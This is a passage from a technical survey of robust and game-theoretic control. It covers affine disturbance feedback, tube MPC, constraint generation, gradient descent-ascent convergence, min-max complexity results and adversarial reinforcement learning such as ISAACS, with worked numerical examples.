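x₃ = (1 + M₁₀ + M₂₀)d₀ + (1 + M₂₁)d₁ + d₂

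This contains no products of unknowns, so the set of safe choices is convex whenever the limits are.

*Relationships between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints* shows that disturbance feedback is equivalent to affine feedback on the current and earlier states, so the change of variables doesn't exclude any linear rule. Disturbance feedback includes open-loop plans, in which every M is zero, and plans with a fixed feedback gain. It is still more restrictive than the exact method, which can choose a separate action for every corner history, but its plan is much smaller. With one control input and a two-dimensional disturbance, a ten-step plan has 10 planned actions and 90 reaction coefficients, while the exact method has 349,525 actions.

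### A worst case without a search

The limits must still hold for every disturbance. Under affine disturbance feedback, each linear limit depends linearly on the disturbances, through a sum such as a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_n·d_n. If every |d_i| is at most δ, the worst case sets each d_i to δ or −δ, whichever matches the sign of its coefficient:

maximum of (a₁d₁ + … + a_n·d_n) = δ(|a₁| + … + |a_n|)

The sum of absolute values on the right is the *1-norm* of the coefficients. For 3d₁ − 2d₂ with δ = 1, the worst case is d = (1, −1), which gives 5. A two-dimensional disturbance over ten steps has 20 components, so summing 20 absolute values replaces a search through about a million corners.

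Each limit has its own worst disturbance, and the formula handles each limit separately. For nonlinear limits, *Robust Game-theoretic Motion Planning over Extended Time Horizons* (2026) applies the same formula to the limit's gradient and adds a term that covers its curvature.

The resulting problem resembles ordinary predictive control without disturbances, except that every limit is tighter by the amount in the formula. Goulart and colleagues minimise the cost of the path the system would follow without disturbances, so the worst case determines which plans they allow but not how they rank them. This is common in robust predictive control.

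Each iteration of a straightforward solver takes time proportional to N⁶, where N is the horizon length, so doubling the horizon multiplies the work by 64. Goulart and colleagues reduce the time to N³, so doubling the horizon multiplies the work by eight. They split the problem into one plan without disturbances and a set of smaller problems that each trace the effect of a single disturbance. The reduction assumes that N is large compared with the number of states and inputs.

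### Tubes around a nominal path

A planner can save even more work by fixing its reactions in advance. It plans a *nominal path* z with actions v, as if there were no disturbance. A fixed feedback rule then pulls the real state back towards that path:

u = v − k(x − z)

For x_next = x + u + d, the deviation e = x − z follows

e_next = (1 − k)e + d

The possible deviations form a *tube* around the nominal path. If the whole tube stays within the limits, so does the real system. The planner ensures this by *constraint tightening*, which means moving each limit inwards by the width of the tube.

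Suppose |d| ≤ 0.3 and the state must satisfy |x| ≤ 1. Without feedback (k = 0), the largest possible deviation grows by 0.3 at every step. With k = 0.5, each step halves the previous deviation, and the disturbance then adds at most 0.3. The table gives the largest deviation and the remaining limit on |z|.

| Step | Deviation, no feedback | Limit on \|z\| | Deviation, k = 0.5 | Limit on \|z\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
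| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 1.2 | No room | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| Unlimited | Grows without limit | No room | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Without feedback, no nominal path is safe for four steps. With feedback, the deviation never exceeds 0.6, the fixed point of the update b = 0.5b + 0.3. This leaves at least the region |z| ≤ 0.4 for the nominal path over any horizon.

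Feedback also uses part of the control range. The correction can be as large as 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so if |u| can be at most 1, the planner must keep |v| at or below 0.7.

This tube is a special case of disturbance feedback. With a gain of 0.5, the controller responds to each disturbance with −0.5 times its size at the next step, then −0.25, −0.125 and so on. After three steps, 0.25 of the first disturbance, 0.5 of the second and all of the third remain, so the 1-norm formula gives 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.525, as in the table.

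Other fixed reactions can do better. *Robust MPC for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2025) uses *deadbeat* reactions, which remove the effect of each disturbance after a set number of steps. Here, reacting with −0.5 twice removes it in two steps and keeps the deviation within 0.45. A single reaction of −1 keeps it within 0.3. The largest correction is still 0.3 in both cases, so a gain of 0.5 is a poor choice for this system. The best gain is harder to see in larger systems, which Goulart and colleagues give as a reason to optimise the reactions along with the path.

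### Nonlinear systems

If the dynamics are nonlinear, the deviation no longer follows a linear equation. In *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025) linearise the dynamics around the nominal path and treat the linearisation error as an additional disturbance. If the state and action stay within a distance τ of the nominal path, this error is at most μτ², where μ depends on the curvature of the dynamics.

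The bound is circular, because a wider tube allows a larger error and a larger error widens the tube. In the scalar example with k = 0.5, adding an error of up to 0.1b² changes the update for the largest deviation to

b_next = 0.5b + 0.3 + 0.1b²

The limit then rises from 0.6 to about 0.70. If the error can reach 0.25b², the update has no fixed point and the tube grows without bound. Leeman and colleagues resolve the circularity by optimising τ at each step, together with the nominal path and the reactions to disturbances.

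They prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too, and the system never breaks a limit. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The controller can measure the full state.
- The dynamics have continuous second derivatives.
- The disturbance is bounded, and the limits on states and actions form a polytope.
- The bound on the linearisation error is correct throughout the permitted region.
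- Around the goal there is a set in which a known linear controller keeps the system safe.

The solver alternates between improving the nominal path and updating the reactions with a Riccati recursion like the one in linear-quadratic games. The table gives the time per iteration in milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, summed over the three main computations.

| System | State variables | Inputs | 15 steps | 30 steps | 40 steps |
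|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | 4 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Landing rocket | 17 | 4 | 19.7 | 59.8 | 133.8 |

The rocket's controller chooses a new action every 50 milliseconds, which is easily enough time to plan over a 15-step horizon but too little for a 30-step one. On a processor built for spacecraft, the main optimisation step alone took about 2.8 seconds with a ten-step horizon.

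The fast rocket controller lacks the full guarantee because it ignores the curvature term, drops the conditions at the end of the horizon, and runs only one solver iteration per time step. It still kept the simulated rocket within all its limits. A controller that planned without the disturbance and only penalised violations broke safety limits significantly and made the rocket oscillate.

Leeman and colleagues tested the complete formulation on the pendulum, using a general-purpose solver that becomes extremely slow as the problem grows. They also estimated μ by sampling, which can miss the point where the dynamics curve most. The experiments therefore support the claims about speed and the guarantee separately, but not yet together on a large system.

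In *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility*, Olucak and Cunis (2026) warn that even one iteration per time step may be too much for a small on-board computer. They instead approximate the value function and the set of safe states in advance. At run time, their method solves one small quadratic program per step and does not plan over a horizon.

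### Building the list of worst cases

The corner, 1-norm and tube methods all use the structure of the problem to find or bound the worst disturbance. A more general method searches for worst cases one at a time. It starts from the observation that a robust plan has finitely many numbers to choose but infinitely many constraints, one for each disturbance in D. Mathematicians call such a problem a *semi-infinite program*. *Constraint generation* solves it by alternating between a planner and an adversary:

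1. Start with a short list of disturbances.
2. The planner finds the best plan against the disturbances on the list. The list leaves out most of D, so the plan's worst cost over the list is a lower bound on the true answer.
3. The adversary searches all of D for the worst disturbance against that plan. The resulting cost is an upper bound, because this plan already guarantees it.
4. If the two bounds are equal, the plan is optimal. Otherwise, add the new disturbance to the list and return to step 2.

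For the cost (u − d)² with u and d in [−1, 1], two rounds are enough:

| Round | Disturbances on the list | Best u | Lower bound | Worst d | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 or 1 | 1 |

The method also breaks the cycle in the lane example, because the planner keeps the old gust on its list when it adds the new one. With only the gust from the left on the list, the planner chooses the left lane, and the bounds are 2 and 9. With both gusts on the list, it chooses the centre lane, and both bounds are 5. The method works even though the game has no saddle point, because it computes the upper value directly.

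*Automatic scenario generation for efficient solution of robust optimal control problems* (Zagorowska, Falugi and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to heating a building. The controller had to keep the indoor temperature within limits for 48 hours, divided into 192 steps. Outdoor temperature, sunshine and heat from inside the building varied unpredictably within known ranges, and 14 constants in the model were also uncertain. Taking every combination of extreme values would give 2⁵⁹⁰ scenarios, or about 4 × 10¹⁷⁷.

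When the model's coefficients could be wrong by 2% in either direction, constraint generation needed five scenarios. When they could be up to 4% too high or 3% too low, it needed 101 scenarios and took five hours. Each resulting controller stayed within the limits in 500 random tests.

Simpler ways of choosing scenarios did worse. In the harder case, Zagorowska and colleagues designed a controller for three scenarios: the expected values, every uncertain quantity at its lowest, and every one at its highest. That controller let the temperature fall 0.5 °C below the limit. Controllers designed for randomly chosen scenarios broke the limits in both cases. In the easier case, a controller designed for 250 random scenarios still broke the limits by 0.1 °C.

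A predictive controller can use the same alternation. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) solves one problem to choose the control sequence, then solves others to find new constraints to add to the first problem.

### When the adversary misses the worst case

The lower bound is valid even if the adversary searches badly, provided the planner solves its own problem exactly, but the upper bound is valid only if the adversary has found the worst disturbance in all of D. A weak adversary can therefore make the bounds meet too early.

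This can happen even with (u − d)². Suppose the list starts with d = 0, so the planner chooses u = 0. The adversary finds a worst case, d = 1, with a cost of 1. With 0 and 1 on the list, the planner chooses u = 0.5, and the lower bound is 0.25. Suppose the adversary then starts its search from the last worst case, d = 1, and makes only small changes that raise the cost. Any small step from d = 1 lowers the cost, so the adversary stays there and reports 0.25. The bounds appear equal and the method stops, even though d = −1 gives a cost of 2.25.

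Checking only the corners is not a reliable fix, because the worst case can lie inside D when the unknown quantity multiplies the state. Take

x_next = ax + u

where a is an unknown constant between 0 and 1. Starting from x = −1, with actions of 1 and then 0, the state is 1 − a after one step and a(1 − a) after two. The second state is 0 at both ends of the range but 0.25 at a = 0.5. A planner that checks only the ends would wrongly conclude that the second state never exceeds 0.1.

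For these reasons, Zagorowska and colleagues call a global search in the adversary's step crucial to ensuring that no violation remains. They used a local solver in their experiments, which can miss the worst case, so the 500 random tests are evidence of robustness but not proof. They also derive a bound on the violation that a local solver might leave. The bound doesn't shrink to zero even when the search is exact, and it can be too loose to be useful for unstable systems.

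To keep the list of scenarios short, the program ignores a new scenario that is very similar to one already on it. In the harder building problem, a loose definition of "similar" stopped the method after two scenarios, and the temperature then went outside its limits by up to 1.5 °C.

Some problems allow an exact search. Mokhtari, Bagrow and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Optimal Network Reduction for Distribution Systems*, simplify models of electricity networks by merging nodes, aiming to keep voltage errors small for all expected patterns of supply and demand. In their approximate model of the network, each error is linear in supply and demand, so the adversary can compute the worst case with the 1-norm formula for a box or a similar formula for an ellipsoid. The nodes can be merged in only finitely many ways, so the method always stops, and its answer is optimal for that model.

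On a real network with 8,387 nodes, constraint generation cut memory use for the ellipsoid more than 18-fold compared with writing out the whole robust problem at once. For the box, writing out the whole problem was faster, taking 4 minutes instead of 19. A simplification based on just two sample patterns merged more nodes than any of the robust ones, but its errors on other samples reached more than 100 times the permitted size.

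In *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control*, Gao, Messerer and colleagues (2025) made the method fast enough to steer a real robot. They represent obstacles as a large cloud of points and the robot as a polygon with a rounded margin. No part of the robot may touch any point, wherever the robot is within an ellipsoid around its predicted position. Each obstacle point therefore creates infinitely many constraints.

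Gao and colleagues' controller keeps a short list of critical obstacle points for each time step. For each point, it finds the part of the robot and the position error that would bring the robot closest to that point, then adds one linear constraint to the planning problem. It allows extra clearance for errors in the robot's heading. They chose points and polygons partly because this description meets the mathematical conditions that the inner search needs, while descriptions using general convex shapes do not.

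The robot replanned 20 times a second and drove through narrow corridors that had previously caused it great difficulty. The planner checks for collisions only at its discrete time steps, so it relies on short steps to avoid collisions between checks.

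## Descending and ascending at once: when gradient methods find a solution

Constraint generation solves a whole optimisation problem for each player in every round. That is too slow when a policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters. Gradient methods instead change all the numbers slightly, many times over. In *gradient descent-ascent*, the controller takes a small step that lowers the cost J while the disturbance takes a small step that raises it:

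u_new = u − η × (slope of J in u)

d_new = d + η × (slope of J in d)

Here η is the step size. If the inputs have limits, each player then moves back to the nearest permitted value, which is called *projection*. The symbols u and d can stand for single inputs, whole plans or the parameters of two policies.

### Circling the solution

The method fails on one of the simplest games there is, J = ud. Its saddle point is (0, 0), because the cost is zero whenever either player chooses zero. The slope in u is d and the slope in d is u, so after one step the squared distance from the saddle point is

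(u − ηd)² + (d + ηu)² = (1 + η²)(u² + d²)

With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 0.5%. After 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large. The point also turns by nearly 6 degrees per step, so it spirals outwards.

Smaller steps only slow this down. With η = 0.01, it takes 10,000 steps to make as many turns, and the distance still grows by 65%. With infinitely small steps, the point circles forever at a constant distance. Updating u first, then using the new u to update the disturbance, keeps the distance bounded but doesn't stop the circling.

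In ordinary minimisation, every small enough gradient step lowers the cost, so the search can't return to an earlier point. In a game, the controller's step lowers the cost and the disturbance's step raises it, so the cost no longer measures progress. Daskalakis and colleagues note that training with such gradient methods is often unstable, oscillating or divergent in practice.

Curvature helps the method converge. The cost u² + ud − d² also has its saddle point at (0, 0), but each player's squared term, which J = ud lacks, pulls that player's variable back towards zero. With η = 0.1, the same method brings the point 19% closer to the saddle point at every step.

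### Looking ahead, or solving the inner problem first

The *extragradient method*, which Korpelevich published in 1976, fixes the problem by taking a trial step, measuring the slopes there, and then applying those slopes from the original point. For J = ud, this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.9901 for η = 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the distance is about 145 times smaller instead of 145 times larger. Each step needs two slope calculations instead of one.

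Another remedy is to find the worst disturbance for the current action before changing the action. The controller then descends on the worst-case cost

φ(u) = maximum over d in D of J(u, d)

A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin lets us compute the slope of φ without knowing how the worst disturbance changes with u. Suppose D is compact, and J and its slope in u are continuous. If exactly one disturbance attains the maximum at u, the slope of φ there equals the slope of J in u with that disturbance held fixed. When the worst disturbance is in the interior of D, the reason is that J is flat in d at its maximum, so a small shift in d has no first-order effect on the cost.

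The cost

J = −u² + 2ud − ½d²

shows the theorem at work. Its slope in d is 2u − d, so the best response is d = 2u, and substituting this gives φ(u) = u². With d held fixed, the slope of J in u is −2u + 2d. At d = 2u this equals 2u, which is also the slope of u².

The inner search has to find the best response accurately, though. If it starts at zero and gets only a quarter of the way there, to d = u/2, the computed slope is −u, which has the wrong sign, so the controller moves away from the solution. The same happens whenever the search stops less than halfway.

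If several disturbances tie for the worst, φ can have a kink. Danskin's theorem then gives its slope in any direction as the largest slope in that direction among the tied disturbances. For (u − d)² with both inputs in [−1, 1], the disturbances −1 and 1 tie at u = 0, and φ = (1 + |u|)² rises from there with initial slope 2 in both directions. Descent with a fixed step keeps jumping across the kink, but it converges if the steps shrink appropriately. Like constraint generation, solving the inner problem first can find the upper value of a game with no saddle point.

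Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, prove a general guarantee for this method. They assume that J is smooth, that its gradient is bounded, and that the inner search always comes within ε of the true maximum. Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient norm of a smoothed version of φ over T steps falls in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor proportional to ε. The assumption about the inner search is difficult to meet, because finding a global maximum can be very hard when J is not concave in d.

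### Local minimax points

For J = −u² + 2ud − ½d², the point (0, 0) minimises the worst-case cost u², but it is not a saddle point. If the disturbance d stayed at zero, the cost would be −u², and the controller could lower it by moving u away from zero. When the disturbance can respond, moving u doesn't help, because d = 2u raises the cost to u².

Jin and colleagues define a *local minimax point* to describe such solutions. A pair (u*, d*) qualifies if, for all u and d within a small distance δ of it,

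J(u*, d) ≤ J(u*, d*) ≤ maximum of J(u, d′) over all d′ within h(δ) of d*

This must hold for every δ below some limit, and h(δ) must shrink to zero along with δ. The left inequality means that no small change in the disturbance raises the cost. The right one means that if the controller changes its action slightly, some nearby disturbance makes the cost at least as high as before. The function h lets the disturbance change by more than the action does. In the example, h(δ) = 2δ works.

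When u and d are single numbers, the following conditions are enough. Both slopes are zero, the curvature J_dd in the disturbance is negative, and

J_uu − J_ud² / J_dd > 0

where J_uu is the curvature in the action and J_ud measures how the inputs interact. The left side is the curvature of the locally worst-case cost. In the example it is −2 + 4 = 2, the curvature of u². Points that pass this test are *strict* local minimax points. A local saddle point is always a local minimax point, but the example shows that the converse is false.

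The true solution may be neither a local minimax point nor even a point where the slopes are zero. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with the cost

J = 0.2ud − cos d

Let u lie in [−1, 1] and d in [−2π, 2π]. The best action is u = 0, where the disturbances π and −π tie for the worst with a cost of 1. Suppose descent-ascent starts at u = 0 and d = π. The slope in u is positive there, so the controller reduces u until it reaches −1. The disturbance settles nearby at about 2.94, where the cost is 0.39. But the worst disturbance for u = −1 is about −3.34, where the cost is 1.65. The method has therefore raised the worst-case cost above its value at u = 0, even though the cost it computed fell.

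### Letting the disturbance learn faster

Finding an accurate best response before every step is expensive. A cheaper compromise updates both players together but gives the disturbance a larger step. Let τ be the ratio of the disturbance's learning rate to the controller's. In continuous time, descent-ascent on −u² + 2ud − ½d² follows

rate of change of u = 2u − 2d

rate of change of d = τ(2u − d)

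A linear system of this kind settles at zero exactly when its matrix of coefficients has a negative trace and a positive determinant. The trace is 2 − τ and the determinant is −2τ + 4τ = 2τ, so the method converges only if τ > 2, which means the disturbance must be updated more than twice as fast as the action.

With finite steps, the ratio must be somewhat larger, and it also has an upper limit. The table shows the long-run change in distance per step when the controller's step size is 0.1.

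| Ratio τ | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.058 | Spirals outwards |
| 2 | 1.020 | Spirals outwards |
| 2.5 | 1.000 | Circles |
| 4 | 0.938 | Converges |
| 8 | 0.748 | Converges |
| 30 | 1.566 | Disturbance overshoots and diverges |

Too slow a disturbance can also make the method converge to a false solution. Change the signs of the squared terms to get

J = u² + 2ud + ½d²

In continuous time, descent-ascent now converges to (0, 0) when τ is below 2. But when u = 0 the cost is ½d², so d = 0 is the least damaging disturbance. With equal learning rates, training would settle on a cost of zero even though a larger disturbance could raise the cost without limit. This false solution becomes unstable when τ is above 2.

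*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves that both examples follow a general pattern. For any sufficiently regular point where the slopes vanish, there is a finite ratio above which the point is stable if it is a strict local minimax point and unstable if it is not. Jin and colleagues had already shown that, apart from degenerate cases, the stable points and the strict local minimax points coincide as the ratio goes to infinity, but no practical algorithm can use an infinite ratio.

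The guarantee holds only if training starts near the solution and uses small enough steps. Fiez and Ratliff show how to calculate the exact threshold for the ratio of the learning rates, but the calculation uses the curvatures at the solution, which are unknown before training, so in practice the ratio is another setting to tune. Wang and colleagues rely on this guarantee when they let the disturbance network in MAGICS learn faster than the controller.

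### Linear-quadratic games

Stronger results hold for linear-quadratic games, where a gradient method only has to find the gains of two linear policies. In the earlier scalar game, with x_next = x + u + d and a cost of x² + u² − γ²d² per step, let u = −kx and d = mx. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is

C(k, m) = (1 + k² − γ²m²) / (1 − (1 − k + m)²)

provided that |1 − k + m| is less than 1, so that the state dies away. At the saddle point, C equals P, the solution of the game's Riccati equation.

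In general, the cost is neither convex in the controller's gains nor concave in the disturbance's. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, prove that a point where both slopes vanish is nevertheless a saddle point under these conditions:

- The two policies together keep the system stable.
- The random starting states cover every direction of the state space.
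- The matrix P for the two policies is positive definite.
- The matrix that compares P with the penalty on the disturbance is invertible. In the scalar game, this means that P is not equal to γ².

Gradient methods can still fail to reach the saddle point. When γ² = 2.5, the saddle point has k = 0.884. If the method starts from k = 0.618, the best gain without an adversary, the cost keeps rising as the disturbance increases m from zero, and it goes to infinity as m approaches 0.618, where the state stops decaying. The inner maximisation therefore has no solution, and gradient ascent drives the system to the edge of instability. This happens because the starting policy's energy ratio, 3.62, exceeds γ². Starting from a gain between 0.82 and 1, for which the ratio is below 2.5, avoids the problem.

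Zhang and colleagues avoid it by reversing the loops. The inner loop finds the controller's best response to a fixed disturbance policy, and the outer loop then adjusts that policy. This works because the game has a saddle point. After each outer step, a projection keeps the disturbance's gains small enough that the inner loop remains an ordinary control problem with a positive cost on the state. In the scalar game, this means keeping 1 − γ²m² positive.

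They prove that this method converges to the saddle point. Convergence is slow at first, but once the method is close, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof assumes that the Riccati equation has a positive definite solution with P < γ², or the matrix version of that condition. It also assumes that the disturbance's gains at the saddle point satisfy the condition that the projection enforces.

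Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, remove both the projection and the assumption about the disturbance's gains. Either player can be in the outer loop, given a suitable starting policy. If the outer-loop player uses a quasi-Newton method, which takes curvature into account, convergence is quadratic, so each step near the solution roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

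Bu and colleagues also warn that a finite cost doesn't prove that the system is stable. In the scalar game with γ² = 4, let k = 0 and m = 0.5. The state grows by half at every step, but each step costs x² − 4(0.5x)² = 0, so the total cost is zero.

Another approach removes the disturbance from the problem and directly minimises the largest amplification it can cause. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, describe this as a policy optimisation problem whose objective can have kinks. In the scalar game, there is a kink at the minimum. For gains k up to 1, the worst disturbance is steady and the energy ratio is 1 + 1/k². For k between 1 and 2, the worst disturbance alternates in sign and the ratio is (1 + k²)/(2 − k)². The ratio is smallest at k = 1, where it equals 2 and its slope jumps from −2 to 6. The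 worst disturbance is not unique at this gain, and descent with a fixed step will keep jumping over the minimum.

When the system's matrices are unknown, a planner can learn the gains from recorded trajectories. One way to do this is *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating the current policies and improving them. Most versions estimate the value matrix P along with the gains, although the final controller doesn't need P. Wu, Zhu and Su (2026), in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, eliminate P. For a system with 12 state variables, four controls and three disturbances, this reduces the number of unknowns from 162 to 84, all of them gains.

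Their method uses a single batch of data and produces the same sequence of policies as an established algorithm that knows the model, so that algorithm's convergence guarantee also applies here. It must start from a stabilising policy, and γ must be large enough for the game to have a solution. The data must also satisfy a rank condition, which roughly means that they vary enough to determine the gains uniquely. Data that meet this condition at one iteration meet it at all of them.

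### What no algorithm can do efficiently in general

For general costs, computer scientists have studied the more modest goal of finding an *approximate stationary point* rather than the best worst case. At such a point, neither player can improve its outcome by more than ε with any permitted change, as estimated from the slopes of J alone. Every local saddle point and local minimax point of a smooth cost satisfies this condition. An approximate stationary point always exists if J is smooth and each player chooses from a compact, convex set.

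How hard it is to find one depends on the curvature of J. In ordinary minimisation, projected gradient descent needs at most about 1/ε² slope calculations. If J is concave in d but not convex in u, and neither player's limits depend on the other's choice, the number of calculations is still polynomial in 1/ε and the dimension. The hard case is when J is neither convex in u nor concave in d.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that the problem is *PPAD-complete* when the limits are joint, meaning that the values one player may choose depend on the other's choice. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. It includes finding a Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of a saddle point in games that need not be zero-sum. Their proof applies even when the joint limits form a polytope and 1/ε, the steepness of J and its curvature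 are all at most polynomial in the dimension. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that when the players have different joint limits, the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as any in the class, even for bilinear costs such as ud.

Joint limits occur in planning, for example when the bound on a friction error is a multiple of the speed and the speed depends on the action. But D is often a fixed set, and it was an open question whether such separate limits make the problem easier. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is still PPAD-hard, even if every input only has to lie between 0 and 1, again with 1/ε, the steepness, the curvature and the range of J at most polynomial in the dimension.

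PPAD-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if some problem in PPAD can't be solved in polynomial time, which nobody has proved. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition for algorithms that learn about J only by querying its value and slopes at chosen points. With the same limits of 0 and 1, any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension in the worst case, even when 1/ε is only polynomial in the dimension and the algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries.

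The problem remains hard even for simple cost functions. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that it is PPAD-hard for quadratic costs over the same box, even if no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms.

These results all need many variables. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, study the problem of finding an approximate resting point of projected descent-ascent when each player chooses just one number between 0 and 1. They prove that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, so making ε 100 times smaller can require ten times as many. Even an algorithm that knows how J is computed can't find such a point in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy,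 unless every problem in the class CLS, which lies within PPAD, has a polynomial-time algorithm.

The proofs construct especially difficult costs, so a particular planning problem may be much easier. For instance, with linear dynamics and a convex cost, J is convex in a fixed list of actions, so the hardness results for separate limits don't apply and a planner can find an approximate stationary point efficiently. But if J is not concave in d, the disturbance at that point may be the worst only locally, and the planner still has to search the rest of D before it can rely on the computed cost.

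## Training a controller and an adversary by reinforcement learning

Gradient methods need the slopes of the cost, which have no convenient formula when a robot's feet slip and strike the ground. *Reinforcement learning* does not need one. It simulates the system many times, records what happens, and shifts a policy towards the actions that worked well. The adversarial version trains two policies from the same records, one for the controller and one for the disturbance.

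Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*. One network learned a task while a second learned to destabilise it, and training alternated between the two. They wanted a policy that could handle modelling errors and conditions absent from training.

The controller in that method maximises its total reward, which can be high even if the controller sometimes fails. Suppose each safe step earns a bonus of 1 and driving faster earns an extra 0.2 per step. A fast policy that leaves the track for 10 steps in every 100 loses 10 and gains 20, so training favours it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested a later version of Pinto's method with a similar bonus on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. Its controllers violated the safety limits heavily, even with no adversary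 present.

### The training loop

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, replaced the total reward with the smallest future safety margin. Their method trains three neural networks. The *critic* takes a state, an action and a disturbance, and estimates the smallest margin from the next state onwards. This estimate is written Q(x, u, d). The controller network gives an action for each state, and the disturbance network gives a disturbance for each state. Training repeats these steps:

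1. Choose a starting state and let the two policies play against each other in the simulator. Both add some randomness to their choices, so that they try a variety of inputs.
2. Store every step of the game: the state, the action, the disturbance, the next state and the margin there.
3. Draw a batch of stored steps, calculate a target for each one, and adjust the critic towards the targets.
4. Adjust the disturbance network in the direction that lowers the critic's score.
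5. Less often, adjust the controller network in the direction that raises the score.

The target for the critic is

target = (1 − β) · g(x′) + β · min { g(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′) }

Here x′ is the next state, u′ and d′ are the inputs the current policies give at x′, and β is a *discount factor* slightly below 1. If the margin at x′ is 0.5, the critic's estimate for what follows is −0.2, and β is 0.9, the target is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.13.

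With β = 1, this would be the Isaacs equation with the two networks in place of the nested maximum and minimum. The networks remove the need to search over u and d, so each step takes little computation even in high dimensions. However, the quality of the target depends on how well the networks choose u and d.

The disturbance network receives the state but not the action, although the disturbance in the safety game can depend on the action. The network can still learn to predict the action, because the controller's action depends only on the state, apart from the randomness added for training.

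### What the discount changes

The discount makes the Isaacs update a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. Fisac and colleagues introduced this discount for one-player safety problems in 2019, and Hsu and colleagues extended it to the two-player game.

The discounted value is never lower than the true one, because the target mixes the smallest margin with the present margin, which is at least as large. This makes dangers in the distant future look smaller. Suppose the margin will stay at 1 for k steps and then be −0.5 for ever. The true value is −0.5, but the discounted value is

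1 − 1.5βᵏ

With β = 0.99, this is positive whenever the failure is more than 40 steps away, so the critic would label a state safe even when failure is unavoidable. With β = 0.999, the same happens beyond 405 steps. Designers therefore want β close to 1, but the closer it is, the less each update reduces the critic's errors.

### Fast disturbances and old opponents

ISAACS updates the critic and the disturbance several times for each update of the controller. This keeps the disturbance close to a best response to the current controller, in line with the convergence theory for descent-ascent.

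Even with a fast disturbance, the controller can overfit to its latest opponent. In the lane example, a driver who trains only against the current worst gust switches between the outer lanes forever. ISAACS guards against this with a *leaderboard* of past controllers and disturbances. From time to time, the current policies join the leaderboard and play the policies already there. When the leaderboard is full, the policies with the worst records drop out.

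At the start of each training game, the program draws a disturbance policy from the leaderboard with probability proportional to e raised to its win rate. If three opponents have win rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, the controller faces them in about 47%, 32% and 21% of games. Even a weak opponent still appears regularly, so the controller loses games if it forgets how to beat it.

The leaderboard resembles the list of worst cases in constraint generation, but it is less strict. Constraint generation finds a plan that handles every disturbance on its list. The ISAACS controller raises its average score over the mixture of opponents it has met, so it can do poorly against an opponent it rarely meets. An opponent that drops off the leaderboard may also become dangerous again.

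### A test with a known answer

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a small simulated car with five state variables, which were its two position coordinates, speed, heading and steering angle. The car had to stay on a straight road, avoid five boxes and never turn more than 90 degrees away from the road's direction. The disturbance could add a bounded error to the rate of change of each of the five variables.

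Five dimensions are few enough for a grid solver, which represented the value function with about 91 million numbers. The critic used less than a thousandth as many. The comparison gave these error rates:

| Error, judged against the grid solution | Rate |
|---|---|
| The critic labelled an unsafe state safe | 1.4% |
| The critic labelled a safe state unsafe | 20.4% |
| The learned controller failed from a truly safe state | 10.4% of safe states |
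| The learned adversary missed a true failure of the controller | 12% of those failures |

Most of the critic's errors were on the cautious side, although the discount pushes its estimates the other way. Some of this caution may have been justified, because the critic evaluates the learned controller, which did fail from some states where a perfect controller could have succeeded.

For the last row, Hsu and colleagues took the states from which the learned controller fails against the grid's worst disturbance, and ran the controller against the learned adversary instead. The car stayed safe in 12% of these cases. This is the most worrying of the four errors, because a weak adversary makes a system look safer than it is, whereas a weak controller makes it look less safe than it could be.

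These rates are good for such a small network, but they don't carry over to other systems. In the six-dimensional chase that Teoh and colleagues used to test MADR, ISAACS missed almost all the unsafe states. The accuracy of ISAACS depends on the problem, and probably also on how carefully it is tuned.

### Why random disturbances are not enough

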